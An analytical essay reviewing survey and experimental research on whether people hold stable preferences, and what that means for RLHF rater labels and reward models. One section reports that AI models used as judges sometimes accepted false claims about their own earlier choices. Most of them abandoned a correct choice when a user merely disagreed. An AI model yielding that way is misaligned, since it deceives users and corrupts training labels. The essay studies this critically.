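A teacher in their study strongly favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of being torn in either interview.

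If 80% of someone's considerations favour the liberal side and she bases each answer on one of them, picked at random, she will give a liberal answer 80% of the time. She is then much like a member of the electorate in which everyone has a 77% leaning. If she draws five considerations and goes with the majority, she will give the liberal answer about 94% of the time. That would explain why people who know more about politics, and so have more considerations to draw on, give steadier answers.

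Zaller and Feldman tested the theory with a survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. The questions were about guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans. One group answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other group discussed the main ideas in the question before answering. Depending on the issue, between 36% and 48% of the first group showed some sign of conflict, as did about 75% of the second.

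People whose remarks all favoured one side also gave more stable answers. Among those who explained themselves after answering, 96% of people with one-sided remarks gave the same answer about aid to Black Americans both times, compared with 57% of those with evenly balanced remarks, although only seven people were in the balanced group. This gap may partly reflect people justifying the answer they had just given, because anyone who changed sides would give different reasons. The group that spoke before answering is a fairer test, and it showed a weaker link. On government services, 73% of people with one-sided remarks gave the same answer both times, compared with 54% of those with balanced remarks. Zaller and Feldman suspect that errors in classifying the remarks weakened the link.

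Their theory also predicts that people who stop to think will recall more considerations and so answer more consistently. The results didn't support this. Among the least politically aware people, the correlation between May and June answers about guaranteed jobs was 0.68 in the group that answered straight away and 0.45 in the group that talked first. However, only the first group was explicitly offered the option of saying they had no interest in the question. Among the least aware, 38% of that group gave no opinion, compared with 4% of the other, so those in it who did answer may already have had firmer views.

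Zaller and Feldman place themselves between Converse and Achen. They agree with Converse that vague questions don't fully explain unstable answers, but they don't think those answers are mostly guesses. The teacher, for example, had real reasons for both answers. In their view, a poll in which 55% of people approve of a president shows that the public's considerations are on balance favourable, even if a different 55% would approve next month.

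This account combines the two views of what a label reflects. A person's mix of considerations exists before the interview and may last for years, which fits the fixed-preference view. But if those considerations conflict, the person's answer depends on which ones come to mind during the interview, as in the no-fact view.

### Does the mix itself change?

In *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined whether changes in people's answers last. They analyzed 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that re-interviewed some of its respondents between 2006 and 2014. If people update their views and keep the new ones, their latest answer should best predict their next, whereas if they drift around settled dispositions, an older answer should predict it just as well. The results were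 complicated but fitted settled dispositions somewhat better than updating. Researchers later applied this kind of analysis to more than 500 of the survey's questions and found even stronger evidence for settled dispositions.

A settled disposition in this sense needn't be a definite opinion, because someone with an unchanging mix of considerations would produce the same pattern as someone with a firm view and occasional lapses. Kiley and Vaisey's result does make it less likely that most of the instability comes from people permanently changing their minds.

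The length of the panel also matters. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that researchers who use short panels tend to find stability, while those who follow people for longer find changes after major life transitions. Values that look stable over four years can therefore still change over twenty.

### From voters to raters

None of these surveys asked people to compare two texts, so Converse's 13 in 20 is not an estimate of how often raters would repeat a label. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply the idea of non-attitudes to RLHF, say that comparing two actual responses is sometimes more direct than giving an opinion on an abstract policy. They think the survey evidence is most relevant when raters judge things like political neutrality, harmfulness or controversial advice.

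The choice between Converse's model and the alternatives affects what developers should do with inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. That makes sense if 30 raters in 100 have fixed preferences on a pair and the other 70 choose at random. But if all 100 choose their preferred response 77% of the time, the 35 who change their answer when asked again have preferences just as strong as the 65 who don't, and removing them gains nothing. Developers would need at least four labels from each rater on the same pair to begin to tell these cases apart, and probably many more.

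If Achen's explanation is right, raters need better instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. A rater who switches between these meanings could give inconsistent labels even if her preferences about both qualities are stable, and clearer instructions would help her. They would help less with a rater who understands the question but is torn, like the voter who wants to help the poor but distrusts big government.

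The problem with averaging many survey questions also applies to reward models, which learn from many pairs at once. A rater's labels may reliably show that she likes both short answers and balanced ones. If the neutral reply about compulsory voting is balanced but long, those two leanings conflict, and even if both are stable, they may not determine which reply she prefers.

Ghafouri and colleagues think that if the rater then picks the neutral reply 75% of the time, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference, provided the variation comes from legitimate considerations. Zaller and Feldman's interpretation of polls supports this, because the 75% would reflect the balance of her considerations.

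## Experiments that change the question or swap the answer

Experimenters try to change people's answers, rather than waiting to see whether they change, as researchers do in panel surveys. They randomly assign people to different versions of a question. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would allow, the version must be the cause. In some studies, experimenters falsely tell people that they gave a different answer.

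### The gamblers at the Four Queens

Slovic builds his case for constructed preferences on research that he and Sarah Lichtenstein began in the 1960s, including an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, the Four Queens. Gamblers there considered pairs of bets such as these, played with 25-cent chips:

- **Safe bet:** 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, 1 chance in 12 of losing 24
- **Long shot:** 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, 10 chances in 12 of losing 5

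Both bets pay 9 chips on average, and gamblers choosing between them split about evenly. When they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they asked more for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% asked more for the long shot.

Psychologists call this a preference reversal. If the gamblers had a ranking of the two bets before anyone asked, they should have ranked the same bet higher whether they were choosing or pricing. Slovic's explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, while people choosing pay more attention to the odds. When researchers replaced money with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%, presumably because naming a price no longer drew people's attention to the size of the prize.

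A defender of fixed preferences could reply that the gamblers' choices show what they want and that pricing distorts it. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found some support for this when they added a sum of cash as another option. Suppose a gambler chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $2 and the long shot at $4. She then chooses between each bet and $3 in cash. If her prices reflect what she wants, she will take the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safe bet, which makes her three choices circular. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. In the rest, people's choices formed a consistent ranking that their prices didn't fit, most often because they had priced the long shot above a sum of cash that they then chose over it.

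But choosing can distort answers too. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one missing, and filled it in so that the two programmes seemed equally good. Judging by the numbers they wrote, only 4% of them would choose the programme that saved more lives. Slovic thinks that people who have to choose look for a reason, and "it saves more lives" is easy to defend. Similarly, a rater might pick the neutral reply about compulsory voting because nobody could criticise her for preferring balance, even though she might give the other reply a higher score.

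Slovic doesn't treat either procedure as the correct one. He endorses the advice he and two colleagues gave to people who design surveys on the value of the environment, which was to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects".

### Prices from a social security number

The bets at the Four Queens were unfamiliar and involved some arithmetic, which may explain why people handled them badly. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) used ordinary goods. They showed 55 business students a cordless keyboard, a trackball, two bottles of wine, a book and a box of chocolates. For each item, students wrote down whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. One of these answers, picked at random, could lead to a real purchase.

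The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 for the keyboard on average, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and nearly everyone valued the better wine above the ordinary one. The students knew which item was worth more to them but seemed not to know how much either was worth, a combination the researchers call coherent arbitrariness.

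The students might have taken the number as a hint about the right price. To rule this out, the researchers played people an unpleasant high-pitched noise and asked how much money they would need to hear it again. The listeners knew exactly what they were pricing. In one version, the starting figure again came from their social security number, and those with higher numbers asked for $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for those with lower numbers.

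The order of the questions also mattered. People asked for $5.56 to hear 300 seconds of the noise if they had just priced a short burst, but $3.65 if they had just priced a long one. According to the researchers, a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, picks her first answer from it more or less arbitrarily, and then keeps her later answers consistent with the first. A rater who scores responses out of 100 could easily do the same. Her scores would be consistent with one another, but their general level would depend on which response she saw first.

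A rater who remembers choosing A over B and B over C can choose A over C just to be consistent, so her consistency is weaker evidence of a prior preference than it looks. The researchers point out that someone with a perfect memory and a respect for logic would never contradict herself, whether or not she started with any preferences.

An anchor can reverse a comparison if the options are close enough, so it could affect AI training even though the Bradley–Terry formula ignores the general level of the scores. The starting figure didn't affect every comparison. It changed the price people put on the noise, but not how annoying they ranked it beside things like missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. But in another experiment, which involved no money, people chose between drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and listening to the noise for various lengths of time. Those who had first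 considered one minute of noise were willing to listen for 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those who had first considered three minutes were willing to listen for 162. If offered two minutes of noise or the drink, a typical member of the first group would therefore drink, while a typical member of the second would listen.

Researchers disagree about how large these effects are. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price, and found that this price had no clear effect on how much they wanted for it. Not every reported failure is convincing.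 On the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that one team of economists misread its own results, which agreed with the original. Still, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the studies on preferences as inconsistent, whereas anchors reliably shift people's estimates of facts. The threefold difference in keyboard prices is probably much larger than the typical effect.

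### Changing the answer on purpose

A gambler who reverses a preference, or a student who follows an anchor, presumably doesn't realise it. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) found that people also give inconsistent answers when they know they are answering the same question again.

Eighty students chose between lotteries that paid out on the roll of a four-sided die, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. Some choices were easy, such as 100 tokens for certain against a lottery that paid 20 tokens on three faces and 101 on the fourth. Others were hard, such as a lottery that paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth against one that paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. In one part of the experiment, the students answered each question several times with other questions in between. In a later part, they answered the same question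 three times in a row and were told this in the instructions.

Ninety percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question when the repetitions were spread out, and 71% did when they came in a row. In both cases, the changes were almost always on hard questions. Students nearly always gave the same answer to easy ones, so carelessness can't be the main cause. In a shorter experiment with stakes ten times higher, half of the participants changed their answer to a single question asked three times in a row.

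The students are unlikely to have forgotten or misread a question they had answered seconds before. Agranov and Ortoleva think most of them were hedging. The researchers paid each student for one of these rounds, chosen at random, so a student who picked the steadier lottery twice and the riskier one once had a two-in-three chance of the steadier lottery if one of those three rounds came up. If she wasn't sure how cautious to be, she might have preferred this mixture to either lottery alone. Many students gave similar reasons in a questionnaire afterwards. Better evidence is that when students could pay one token for a computer to toss a coin for them, 29% did so at least once.

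On this interpretation, a person can give inconsistent answers and still have a stable preference, because she prefers the mixture. A rater who likes both replies about compulsory voting might want a chatbot to give sometimes one and sometimes the other. If she picks the neutral reply two times out of three, the Bradley–Terry model will give it a slightly higher score, by 0.69, and a chatbot trained hard enough on that gap could end up giving only the neutral reply. But most raters have no lottery to hedge, so they may have less reason to mix their answers.

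Agranov and Ortoleva admit that their experiment can't rule out that a person's tastes shift at random from one question to the next, even when the questions are seconds apart. Adeney designed an experiment to separate the possible reasons people choose mixtures, and concluded that random variation explains most of these choices, while incomplete preferences and a real taste for mixing explain only a small part. But Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, reproduced the original inconsistency and couldn't explain it by the difficulty of the task or by mental strain. In their data, the inconsistency was associated with conflicts between the features of a lottery that stand out most, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes. This is close to Zaller and Feldman's account of voters with conflicting considerations, and it doesn't require anyone to want a mixture.

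### Plott's reply

The economist Charles Plott offered the best-known defence of stable preferences against experiments like these. In 1979 he and David Grether set out to discredit preference reversals as they applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible problems with the earlier studies, including that psychologists had run them, and designed an experiment to address them, but the reversals remained. Plott later proposed the discovered-preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but discover them through practice, feedback and real incentives, so their first answers in an unfamiliar task are a poor guide to what they want.

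Incentives alone don't seem to stop people from reversing their preferences. Slovic describes two studies from 1982 in which economists raised the stakes, and in one of them they put the money on the desk in front of the participants. Many people still reversed their preferences. Two later teams, Chu and Chu and then Cox and Grether, eliminated the reversals by using markets in which people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and lost money whenever they were inconsistent.

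Inconsistency can cost money. Suppose the gambler prefers the safe bet but prices it at $2 and the long shot at $4, and will buy or sell at those prices. If she owns the long shot, a trader can swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, then buy the safe bet from her for $2 and sell her back the long shot for $4. She ends up with the bet she started with and $2 less, and the trader can do it again.

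She will soon learn to stop this, but she could become consistent either by lowering her price for the long shot or by choosing it over the safe bet. She learns from losing money that her answers have to agree, but not which one was right. If she were discovering a preference she already had, her starting point shouldn't matter, and people with similar tastes who began from different anchors should end up in about the same place.

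Ariely and colleagues tested this with repeated auctions. Groups of six to eight students bid for the chance to earn money by listening to the noise, after considering a payment of either 10 cents or a dollar. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the 10-cent groups didn't catch up with the dollar groups. Students in the dollar groups earned an average of 59 cents per noise, and those in the 10-cent groups earned 8 cents. The students were apparently learning what the rest of their group would bid. However, nine rounds may be too few, and only 53 students took part, so the result isn't decisive against Plott.

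Agranov and Ortoleva also considered his hypothesis. If the students had been discovering their preferences, their inconsistency should have faded as the experiment went on, but 71% of them were still inconsistent in the later part, after 40 rounds of practice. However, they practiced without feedback, because they didn't learn how their lotteries had turned out until the end.

Plott may be right about settings like the markets that eliminated the reversals, but raters don't work in them. A rater who picks the reply she likes less usually loses nothing and never learns of the mistake. Paying raters more for agreeing with each other would probably make their labels more consistent, but they would be learning to predict other raters, much as the students learned to predict the other bidders.

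### Swapping the answer

In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly switched the photographs, handed people the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. When they missed a switch, they explained, often confidently and in detail, why they had picked a face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a later study of moral opinions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

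In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to AI feedback. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked each of them to pick the better chatbot response in 20 pairs from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. After each choice, the two responses disappeared. On half of the trials, the participant then saw a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and had to write why it was better. On four of these trials per person, 200 in all, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

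Participants objected on 18 of the 200 trials, so by Wu's count 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. One participant, asked about Lucifer's name "morning star", chose an answer about the planet Venus. On the next page she saw the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu also used AI models to compare each explanation with the two responses, and checked the results by hand:

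| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the response they chose | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Remarks too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91% figure is therefore easy to misread. Among the 111 cases where the participant didn't object and the explanation could be matched to one of the responses, it fitted the original choice in 69 (62%). For example, one participant praised a response for going into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of the one she had chosen but not of the one on the screen. She evidently didn't read the new page carefully, but if anything, her explanation is evidence that she had a reason for her choice and remembered it, at least for a few seconds.

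Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly said that the response was not the one they had chosen. A participant who complained that the text was bad but didn't mention a switch was counted as not having noticed. 40% of the participants showed some sign of awareness during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick afterwards. They may have assumed that the website or their own memory was wrong, and seen no point in objecting.

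Poor memory could explain many of the other cases. The participants had read 20 pairs of short texts on unrelated subjects. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%, so many of the pairs must have been close or confusing. Someone with a slight but real preference for one of two similar paragraphs could easily forget which was which once she could no longer see them, and still prefer the same one every time she read both.

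Wu infers that the labels are unreliable, and argues that people who privately notice a swap but don't object produce "the same corrupted training signal". That would be true if the labelling software reversed their choices. In ordinary labelling, though, the dataset records the response the rater clicked, usually while both were still on the screen. Wu's experiment instead casts doubt on raters' written explanations. Developers who use these explanations to check the labels should worry that a rater can give plausible reasons for either response. Wu also trains reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but the 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong in practice.

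A stronger test would be to show people the same pair again after the swap and ask them to choose again. If they return to their original choice, the swap changed what they remembered choosing but not what they preferred. In studies Wu cites, people's later choices between faces instead leaned towards the face they wrongly believed they had picked, and people whose political answers had been secretly reversed changed how they intended to vote. These results are much stronger evidence that preferences are constructed than a failure to notice the swap is, but the studies were about faces and politics, and Wu's own participants never chose again.

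### Fifteen AI judges

If people are this easy to mislead about their own choices, developers might prefer to use AI models as raters. Wu tested fifteen models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 200 pairs of responses from the same dataset. Each model chose a response and explained why. Wu then told it, in a friendly tone, that it had preferred the other response, and asked it to elaborate.

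Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the false claim, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. This seems much better than the human result, but the models could reread their original choice and reasons in the conversation, while the human participants had to rely on memory.

In another version, Wu left out the reasons and kept only the model's one-line choice. Four models then accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, so it had apparently relied on matching the claim against its own explanation. But six models still caught nearly every false claim, and one did better without its reasons. The large jump that Wu mentions in his summary therefore occurred in only a few models.

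Social pressure had a far more consistent effect. Wu correctly told each model which response it had chosen, then said, without giving a reason, that he thought the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models that took this test without a technical fault, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. So a model that firmly corrects a false statement about its choice may still abandon that choice as soon as someone disagrees with it.

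It can be reasonable to reconsider when someone disagrees, and an AI judge that labels each pair once, with no reply, would never face this kind of pressure. A developer could also keep her own opinion out of the instructions. But if she lets it show, the judges may well repeat it in their labels, and a thousand labels produced this way would agree closely with each other. Replacing human raters with AI judges swaps one set of elicitation effects for another that needs its own tests. Even if a judge resisted all of these effects, the developer could not learn what people prefer from its labels unless she had already compared them with people's labels.

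### What remains when the manipulation ends

If an experimenter can change people's answers by changing an anchor, a response format or a starting question, the answers depend on how they are elicited. The evidence for this is strong for hard choices, although the size of any particular effect is uncertain. This undermines the assumption that a rater would have given the same label however the developer had asked.

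A person whose answer was manipulated may still have had an underlying preference. The students with high social security numbers paid too much for the keyboard, but they still wanted it more than the trackball. To show that someone has no stable preference, an experimenter would have to show that no trace of an earlier leaning appears in any other procedure or returns once the manipulation wears off.

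Preferences sometimes return to a baseline after a decision. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but the shifts had disappeared a week later and, in a second experiment, within 15 minutes. They conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and aren't bound by them afterwards. This fits Slovic's view of how people decide, but a defender of fixed preferences would also expect a baseline. In a more extreme case, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec) reports that people who had tried a sample of an experience still had no settled sense of whether it was good or bad. For some experiences, then, there may be hardly any baseline to return to. A single session can't show whether a rater has a baseline preference between two chatbot replies, because a preference she constructed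 for her first answer may still affect her second.

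## Same rater, same question: how often the answer changes

To find out whether a rater's preference lasts beyond one session, researchers have to ask her again on another day. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) note that people who collect labels usually check whether different annotators agree. They argue for also checking intra-annotator agreement, which is how often one annotator gives the same item the same label again, and they found that published studies seldom report it. Some of the best evidence therefore comes from people choosing between patients rather than between chatbot replies.

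### Who should get the kidney?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies started with 82 people, who answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make people less likely to recognise a comparison and repeat their last answer from memory.

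In three of the six comparisons, nearly everyone chose the same patient, but the other three divided people. In one of those, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants. The second would gain 20 years and had one dependant, but had waited longer and could work more hours afterwards. People chose the first patient 63% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues define a person's stability on a comparison as the share of her answers that match the one she gave most often. Average stability was about 99% on the comparisons where people agreed and 86–88% on the divisive ones. Clicking on the wrong patient probably doesn't explain much of the difference, because a window asked people to confirm every choice and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which 8–20% of people changed their verdict on dilemmas,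 like the trolley problem, about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight details about each patient. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, so the sample probably leaves out many of the least careful people. Six comparisons again came up twice per session. Seven of the eight details favoured the same patient in two of these comparisons, while equal numbers of details favoured each patient in the other four. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and they were most consistent when nearly all the details favoured the same patient.

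These percentages make people look more consistent than an ordinary retest would. Someone who gives her usual answer 80% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The researchers also identify her usual answer after seeing all her choices, which makes departures from it look rarer. If she answered six times by tossing a coin, she would depart from her "usual" answer about 34% of the time on average, not 50%, so a 20% departure rate is more than half the rate expected from guessing.

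### Why hard choices don't settle it

Keswani and colleagues also found that people changed their answers to repeated comparisons more often when the choice was harder for them. To measure difficulty, the researchers used each person's answers to the other comparisons to estimate how much weight that person gave each detail, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. They treated a choice as harder when the two patients' scores were closer. They conclude that unstable answers are not just "random noise", because they depend on how people make the decision.

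But the Bradley–Terry model predicts wavering on hard choices even for a rater with fixed preferences, since she errs more often as the score gap shrinks. The no-fact view predicts this too, because a hard comparison offers good reasons on both sides. The result does show that people brought something stable to the task, since their answers to one set of comparisons predicted where they would waver on another. That could be a complete ranking of patients or just a lasting set of concerns.

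The effect of time is more informative because random slips alone would leave older answers as good a guide as recent ones, as in Converse's panel. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session and checked how often the models from different sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12).

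This suggests that some people's priorities drifted a little over two weeks. It can't detect values that people form anew each day, which Keswani and colleagues called preference noise in their earlier simulations, because such values would differ as much after a day as after a week. A researcher could detect those by asking each repeated question twice per session and checking whether people agree with themselves more within a session than between sessions.

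The researchers then divided people according to whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median:

| | More stable models | Less stable models |
|---|---|---|
| More stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less stable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with more stable answers tended to rely on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or worked out what mattered most to them, as Plott's discovered-preference hypothesis would predict. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

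The 153 people who were less stable on both measures seemed to weigh many details and to change the weights a lot from session to session. However, someone who clicked at random would look much the same, because a model fitted to 60 random answers will usually put some weight on every detail, and different weights each time. The measure of how far a person's weights have moved is also a running total, so it can't fall. These people answered faster than the 55 with less stable answers but more stable models, so some of them may have thought less about their choices.

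The researchers also trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and tested it on the rest. Its error rate averaged 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. When they instead trained a single version of GPT-2 on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model made more errors for every group.

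Part of this gap is unavoidable. If a person departs from her usual answer 20% of the time for no predictable reason, even a perfect model will be wrong about her 20% of the time. In the least stable group, models usually became less accurate as they predicted later sessions, which is a better sign of changing preferences than the gap itself. Random slips around a fixed preference would make a model equally inaccurate in every session. However, accuracy would also decline if people became more careless as the study went on.

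### Two chatbot replies, three days apart

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to the work that raters do. Researchers took questions people had asked ChatGPT and generated two new replies to each, one that drew on personal information about the person asking and one that did not. An AI model selected the pairs with the largest relevant differences. The people who had asked the questions then said which reply they would rather receive, and whether it was much better or only slightly better.

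Ten of the raters judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They made the same choice 74% of the time when they had first called the reply much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

Bradley–Terry predicts that strong preferences will be more stable, but 74% seems low for them. If "much better" meant a score gap of 3, people should have chosen the same reply again about 90% of the time. They were also judging replies to their own questions, so they had more reason than a hired rater to care which reply they got.

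When raters had a slight preference, they picked the same side again 59% of the time, which is somewhat better than the 41% or so expected from guessing. Guessing would match less than half the time because people could also answer "about the same", as they did in 18% of the judgements that the researchers kept, and switching to that answer counted as a change. The 59% is based on 29 slight preferences from at most ten people, so the true figure could be quite different.

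### A greeting worth 10, 50 and 100

Scores for single replies can vary much more widely. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for inconsistencies in PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people scored chatbots' replies. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

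They sorted the 44 cases into four categories, each with its own suggested treatment:

| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A correct answer about geocaching, scored 89 and 15 | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | The neutral reply about Kanye West, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the elicitation and interpret the label with caution |
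| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a view about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | Use the label for training |

These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels, because the researchers chose the 44 cases for having two differing scores from the same person for the same reply. The 57% of cases that they call non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent labels only.

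The content of a case also largely determined its category. A case typically counted as a non-attitude if the researchers couldn't think of a preference someone might plausibly hold about it. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes, as were seven of the eight about facts, but none of the 18 about tastes, values or creative tasks were. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as support for their taxonomy, but their coding rules made the pattern very likely.

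The scores alone hardly distinguish the two largest categories, non-attitudes and constructed preferences, which had average differences of 36.5 and 33.1 points. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical.

Even the person who scored the greeting may have had an opinion of it. She might have thought it was fine without knowing whether "fine" deserves 50 or 100, much as Achen's voters might not have known what counted as agreeing with a policy. The score of 10 is harder to explain this way. But she would probably have chosen the greeting over a rude one every time, as the students with anchored prices still preferred the keyboard to the trackball. An unstable score is therefore weaker evidence against a stable ranking than an unstable choice would be.

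Ghafouri and colleagues also report that scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM, or 20%. The prompt was identical in 135 of those 136 pairs, but the reply was the same in only 65. About half of the 136 pairs therefore don't show instability, since a consistent rater can give different replies different scores. In an appendix, they use the same similarity cutoff but count 43,933 pairs, with 55% inconsistent, presumably because they include many more pairs with different replies.

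### The same request in different words

In the other dataset they used, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI model were. Nobody scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests with similar meanings. They judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words:

| What both requests asked about | Average scores | People whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
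|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

In the most striking case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. But people scored the first request 15 points higher on average, so many of them probably saw a difference. Perhaps ignoring alarms sounds more reckless, or maximizing a reactor's power sounds more like an engineer's job. If the wording changed what people thought they were judging, even a rater with stable views would change her score.

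The app requests are better evidence of individual instability. Their average scores were almost the same, so the people who changed their scores by more than 30 points can't all have moved in the same direction. Raters may still have had reasons to treat these requests differently, because one asks for detailed steps and the other mentions not exploiting the weaknesses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone could regard any difference in wording as meaningful. Most people thought both Goldman Sachs requests were harmless and scored them near zero, which left little room for inconsistency.

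The researchers also say that 36% of the paired scores in PluriHarms differed by at least 15 points. This is a poor measure of instability, because more than half of those paired scores came from four pairs in which the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other. On these four pairs, 8% of the answers scored the more harmful request lower by more than 15 points. For example, one person gave 100 to a request about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. It's hard to think of a view of harm that would justify this, but someone who briefly misread the scale could easily have done it, and Ghafouri and colleagues say they can't rule that out.

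### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Their measure of inconsistency doesn't require raters to score the same item twice. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of the same number of prompts.

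This mostly measures how sharply a rater distinguishes between prompts on the same theme. Suppose two raters each score five prompts about self-harm. One gives 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and the other gives 20, 40, 60, 90 and 100. If they use the scale similarly elsewhere, the second rater will count as much more inconsistent. But she might give the same scores next month, and she might be right that some of the prompts are much worse than others.

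The first rater is also near the top of the scale, where her scores have less room to vary. This may help explain why the more consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take the difference as a sign that inconsistency makes harm judgements more permissive, but it could instead come from how they measured inconsistency.

To see how much the choice of raters matters, they repeatedly drew groups of five and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Removing inconsistent raters therefore seems to have reversed about 11% of the verdicts. The published 18.6% is close to what the two counts give when added together (28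 of 150).

A reversal also doesn't show which verdict was right. Leaving out the more permissive raters would cause some borderline prompts to be labeled harmful even if every rater's views were stable. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

### Inattention and richer noise models

A simpler explanation for all these inconsistencies is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. This makes it unlikely that a few careless people produced all of them. But a rater who passes a check can still lose interest when scoring a greeting, so inattention would also produce more inconsistency on dull content. Greetings and similar exchanges made up 18 of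 the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM.

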